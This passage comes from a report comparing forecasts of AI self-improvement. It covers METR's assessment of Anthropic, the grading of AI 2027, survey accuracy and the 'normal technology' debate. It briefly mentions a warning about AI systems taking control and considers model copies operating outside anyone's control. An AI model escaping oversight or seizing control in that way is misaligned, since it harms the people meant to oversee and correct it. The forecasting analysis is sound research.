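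Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published slower forecasts earlier in the year. According to the summary in *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, it gave AI R&D parity a 19% chance by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028 (up from 15%), with a median in early 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains part of the change. Agents' 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check appeared to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas the author had expected a factor of about four.

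### Sceptics of 2027

In response to the AI Futures Project's update, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, not the step from SAR to TED-AI, which might depend on collecting data from other professions. Someone who already expected a delay at that step therefore has no reason to change their mind. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR.

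Tadepalli's next objection applies to both. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give researchers more computing power as they become more productive. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a Redwood Research model predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. That extra 0.24 is more than the 0.18 (20% of 0.9) that METR's guess leaves for all causes other than AI. However, the evidence METR used to divide the credit is redacted and may cover this point. The company might also have bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case AI would deserve some of the credit.

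Tadepalli also finds the reported labour uplifts implausible. If the parallel penalty λ is 0.5, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, the latest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast as GPT-5.2 does.

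The OpenAI figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from another company, so Anthropic's full uplift could be considerably higher. But Tadepalli calculates that if the uplift were about 1.3, AI labour would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%. The dates based on a 1.7x pace would then have little support. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

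Google DeepMind's recent models are a further reason to doubt that better internal AI is now decisive. If it were, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind, but DeepMind has largely caught up in public releases. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still trail internally.

### Comparing the forecasts

The table compares the main forecasts. In the last column, "company" marks forecasts about AI developers and their own agents, and "general" marks those about AI as a whole.

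| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Main condition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Company |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Company |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | The acceleration compounds | Company |
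| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown | Company |
| ronbodkin, November 2026 | TED-AI | February 2029 | Hard-to-check judgement improves slowly | Company |
| Jack Clark, quoted by Apolo | AI able to build its successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | None given | Company |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | None given | Company |
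| Kwa's model for METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | Median 2032 | Growth in computing power and algorithms continues | Company |
| METR's pilot, August 2025 | Threefold acceleration | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | None | General |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | None given | General |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years | None given | General |
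| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100, to which both groups give 80% | General |

None of these forecasts is about self-improvement among agents that don't share a single operator. Christiano's warning comes closest, but it is about AI systems taking control, not whether they would then improve themselves.

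Forecasters could not apply the company milestones to a network unchanged. The definitions of Automated Coder, AI R&D parity and SAR all depend on whom a company would rather fire, and a network with many owners has no common staff and nobody to make that choice. A forecast for a network would need its own milestone, such as the date by which the same model can write the next useful tool twice as fast with the network's newest tools as with six-month-old ones. For copies outside anyone's control, the milestone could be the date by which they have trained a model better than any they could download.

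## How have the forecasts fared, and why do forecasters disagree?

Most forecasts of self-improvement have deadlines in 2027 or later, so nobody can grade them yet. But some of the same forecasters made predictions about 2025 and 2026, which we can compare with what happened.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, pass human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario also gave interim figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.

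Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed progress on each quantitative prediction as a percentage of the pace the scenario expected. For example, a result expected after six months that took nine would score 67%. In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

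| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising during 2025 | Behind schedule |

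The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on the comparison curve. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the original graph, which contained an error.

The last row matters most for self-improvement. The AI Futures Project had assumed that AI was already helping researchers a good deal in early 2025. It lowered that estimate after METR published its trial in which AI slowed software developers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

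Preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised the overall grade to about 75%, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in their August update. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The table shows how much the grade matters if we simply stretch that timeline.

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
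|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates in the first row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the scenario assumes that every part of it runs late by the same proportion, which has turned out to be wrong. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

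### Later, then earlier

The team moved its dates later during 2025, as it lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping. In 2026 it moved them earlier at each update.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | New evidence or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Lower estimate of AI's help in 2025 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster METR trend, newly tested models |
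| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates based on coding uplift and revenue |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed impressive. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by about six months.

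The November update concerned SAR, a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the forecasters thought it likely in 2027.

Forecasters can reasonably change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but if they can tell which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. Three moves in the same direction within a year suggest that the team was adjusting too slowly, though three is a small number and the dates had moved the other way the year before.

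### The surprise of November 2026

METR's findings imply an AI-driven pace of 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

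A miss like this should greatly reduce confidence in a model. Suppose someone was 90% sure the model was sound and gave a 1.7x pace a 40% chance if it wasn't. After seeing that pace, they should be only about 47% sure the model was sound.

But the miss doesn't show which part of the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion. And the miss doesn't show that the model is wrong about later stages, such as how quickly SAR would lead to superintelligence. METR's estimate could also be too high. At the low end of its range, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.2x, as Greenblatt expected.

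Estimates of how much AI raises the productivity of research labour are hard to reconcile. The August update cited Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, that would have grown to about 2x by early November, but Cotra calculates that METR's findings require about 10x.

### Scores from larger groups

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

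| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
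| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were close for research problems and mathematics, too high for software and too low for cybersecurity. The largest error was for revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The survey's starting value for revenue was out of date, but many respondents also expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, and the true figure was about 4.8. The respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

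Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about self-improvement. Two forecasters can predict the same score and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

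Superforecasters haven't clearly done better than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, so the overall result may hide differences on AI. Epoch AI cites another study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

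A single wrong number can throw off a longer-range model. In 2020, Cotra used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power AGI might need, and from that, when it would arrive. Davidson added self-improvement in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that both were close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve roughly fourfold at the assumed rate and 240-fold at the actual one. Cotra had taken the low figure mainly from one study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

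In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that is now close. AI's recent proofs support the forecast in mathematics, but it also covers biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the prediction more precisely before arguing against it.

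### The same evidence, used repeatedly

Forecasters who use different models often feed them the same measurements, many of them from METR.

| Forecast | Evidence from METR | Other shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Time horizons | AI companies' revenue |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Time horizons, trial of software developers | Anthropic staff surveys, Greenblatt's estimate |
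| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic staff reports and automation data |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic staff reports, as a check |

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time for uplift. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

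A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as a group of n forecasts with related errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the forecasts' errors. Six forecasts are worth about 1.7 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasts, but it is probably high for the six methods in the November update, because they draw on so few sources.

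The agreement among the forecasts suggests that the 2027 date doesn't depend much on which formula the forecasters chose. It doesn't rule out an error in the data, which would move most of the dates in the same direction.

### What forecasters disagree about

Some disagreements are about definitions. A company that says its AI built its own successor might mean that a model suggested many small changes and a program kept the ones that worked, or that AI had replaced the creativity of the world's research community. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this point in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees another.

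Other disagreements are about how strong the self-improvement loop is. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to *AI 2027* but expected its events to come much later, because experiments can take weeks, months or years and agents need a lot of context about their organisation.

Greenblatt and Cotra seem at first to disagree about the loop in the same way. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times. Cotra's figures are 10 and 2. In both cases, however, the overall speed-up is close to the labour uplift raised to the power of 0.3:

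1.6^0.3 ≈ 1.15 and 10^0.3 ≈ 2.0

The two uplifts don't measure exactly the same work, but comparing them suggests that forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI helps researchers, not how much the researchers' extra work speeds up progress. By this rule, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires an uplift of about 2.4, and a speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 6.

That makes the quality of the evidence on uplift very important. Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of twofold in February, before the fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds the rate of change striking but doubts the absolute figures, citing METR's early trial of developers. If staff always overstate their gains by the same proportion, the trend could be right even though the figures are too high.

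People also disagree about the redacted evidence. Cotra, who had not seen it, calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in years. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. METR's conclusion therefore deserves some weight from outsiders, but less than data they could check.

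Finally, forecasters disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in April was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Salvaggio describes a test of less checkable work, in which researchers gave agents questions from machine-learning papers that were not yet public and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

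Narayanan's team also distinguishes capability from reliability. One agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, while another might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can safely leave the first agent unsupervised on the tasks it handles well, but not the second. The team found that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically.

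These results are a better objection to forecasts of AI that can do every job than to forecasts of faster AI research, because much of that research consists of programming and experiments with measurable outcomes. The same is true of Tadepalli's point about other professions.

### The case for gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known alternative to the fast forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that new methods must first become useful products, then people must adopt them, and finally organisations and laws must adapt. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners who simply replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little, and it took about 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electric power.

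They expect similar delays with AI. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work, so even if AI did it instantly, engineers would be at most 1.5 times as productive. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result still take human time. Medical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and a smarter AI cannot simply skip them.

In September 2026, Narayanan applied this reasoning to Anthropic's automation data, arguing that even if agents did every task people could specify, the work between those tasks would remain and people would still limit the pace. Narayanan also noted that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown if researchers using the same models converge on the same ideas.

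*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence about the pace of AI. A stronger reply is that a company automating its own research can skip most of the delays, because it can use its agents the day it builds them, without waiting for customers or regulators to adapt. Adoption outside the companies has also been faster than forecasters expected, as the revenue figures show, although buying AI is much easier than reorganising work around it.

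The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility of self-improvement within a year, but denies that it would quickly transform the economy or produce superintelligence. Someone could expect both SAR in 2027 and decades of economic adjustment without contradiction. The two sides actually disagree about whether people will remain a bottleneck in AI research.

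### What would count against each side

Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks would not cause a sudden break. This prediction would be wrong if agents took over nearly all of a company's tasks and its progress then kept speeding up, with people no longer limiting it. Better performance on open-ended research would be weaker evidence against the prediction, because Narayanan already accepts that agents may soon overcome their current weaknesses there.

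The clearest evidence against Lifland and colleagues' forecast would be reaching the end of 2027 without SAR, but an earlier check is possible. One version of their analysis assumes that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The added speed therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same proportion every six months, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. If the multiple were still close to 1.7 then, that would be evidence against a loop that compounds this quickly, though not against a slower one.

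In an argument Redwood Research published in April 2026, Greenblatt promised to radically shorten the forecast if convinced that Anthropic's AI was as useful as making all the company's staff work four times as fast. At the time, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the AI was that useful.

Both sides have also made exceptions. Narayanan's framework applies only until some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, and the forecast of SAR in 2027 applies only if companies don't deliberately slow down. If they do, SAR might not arrive by the end of 2027, and the forecast would remain untested.
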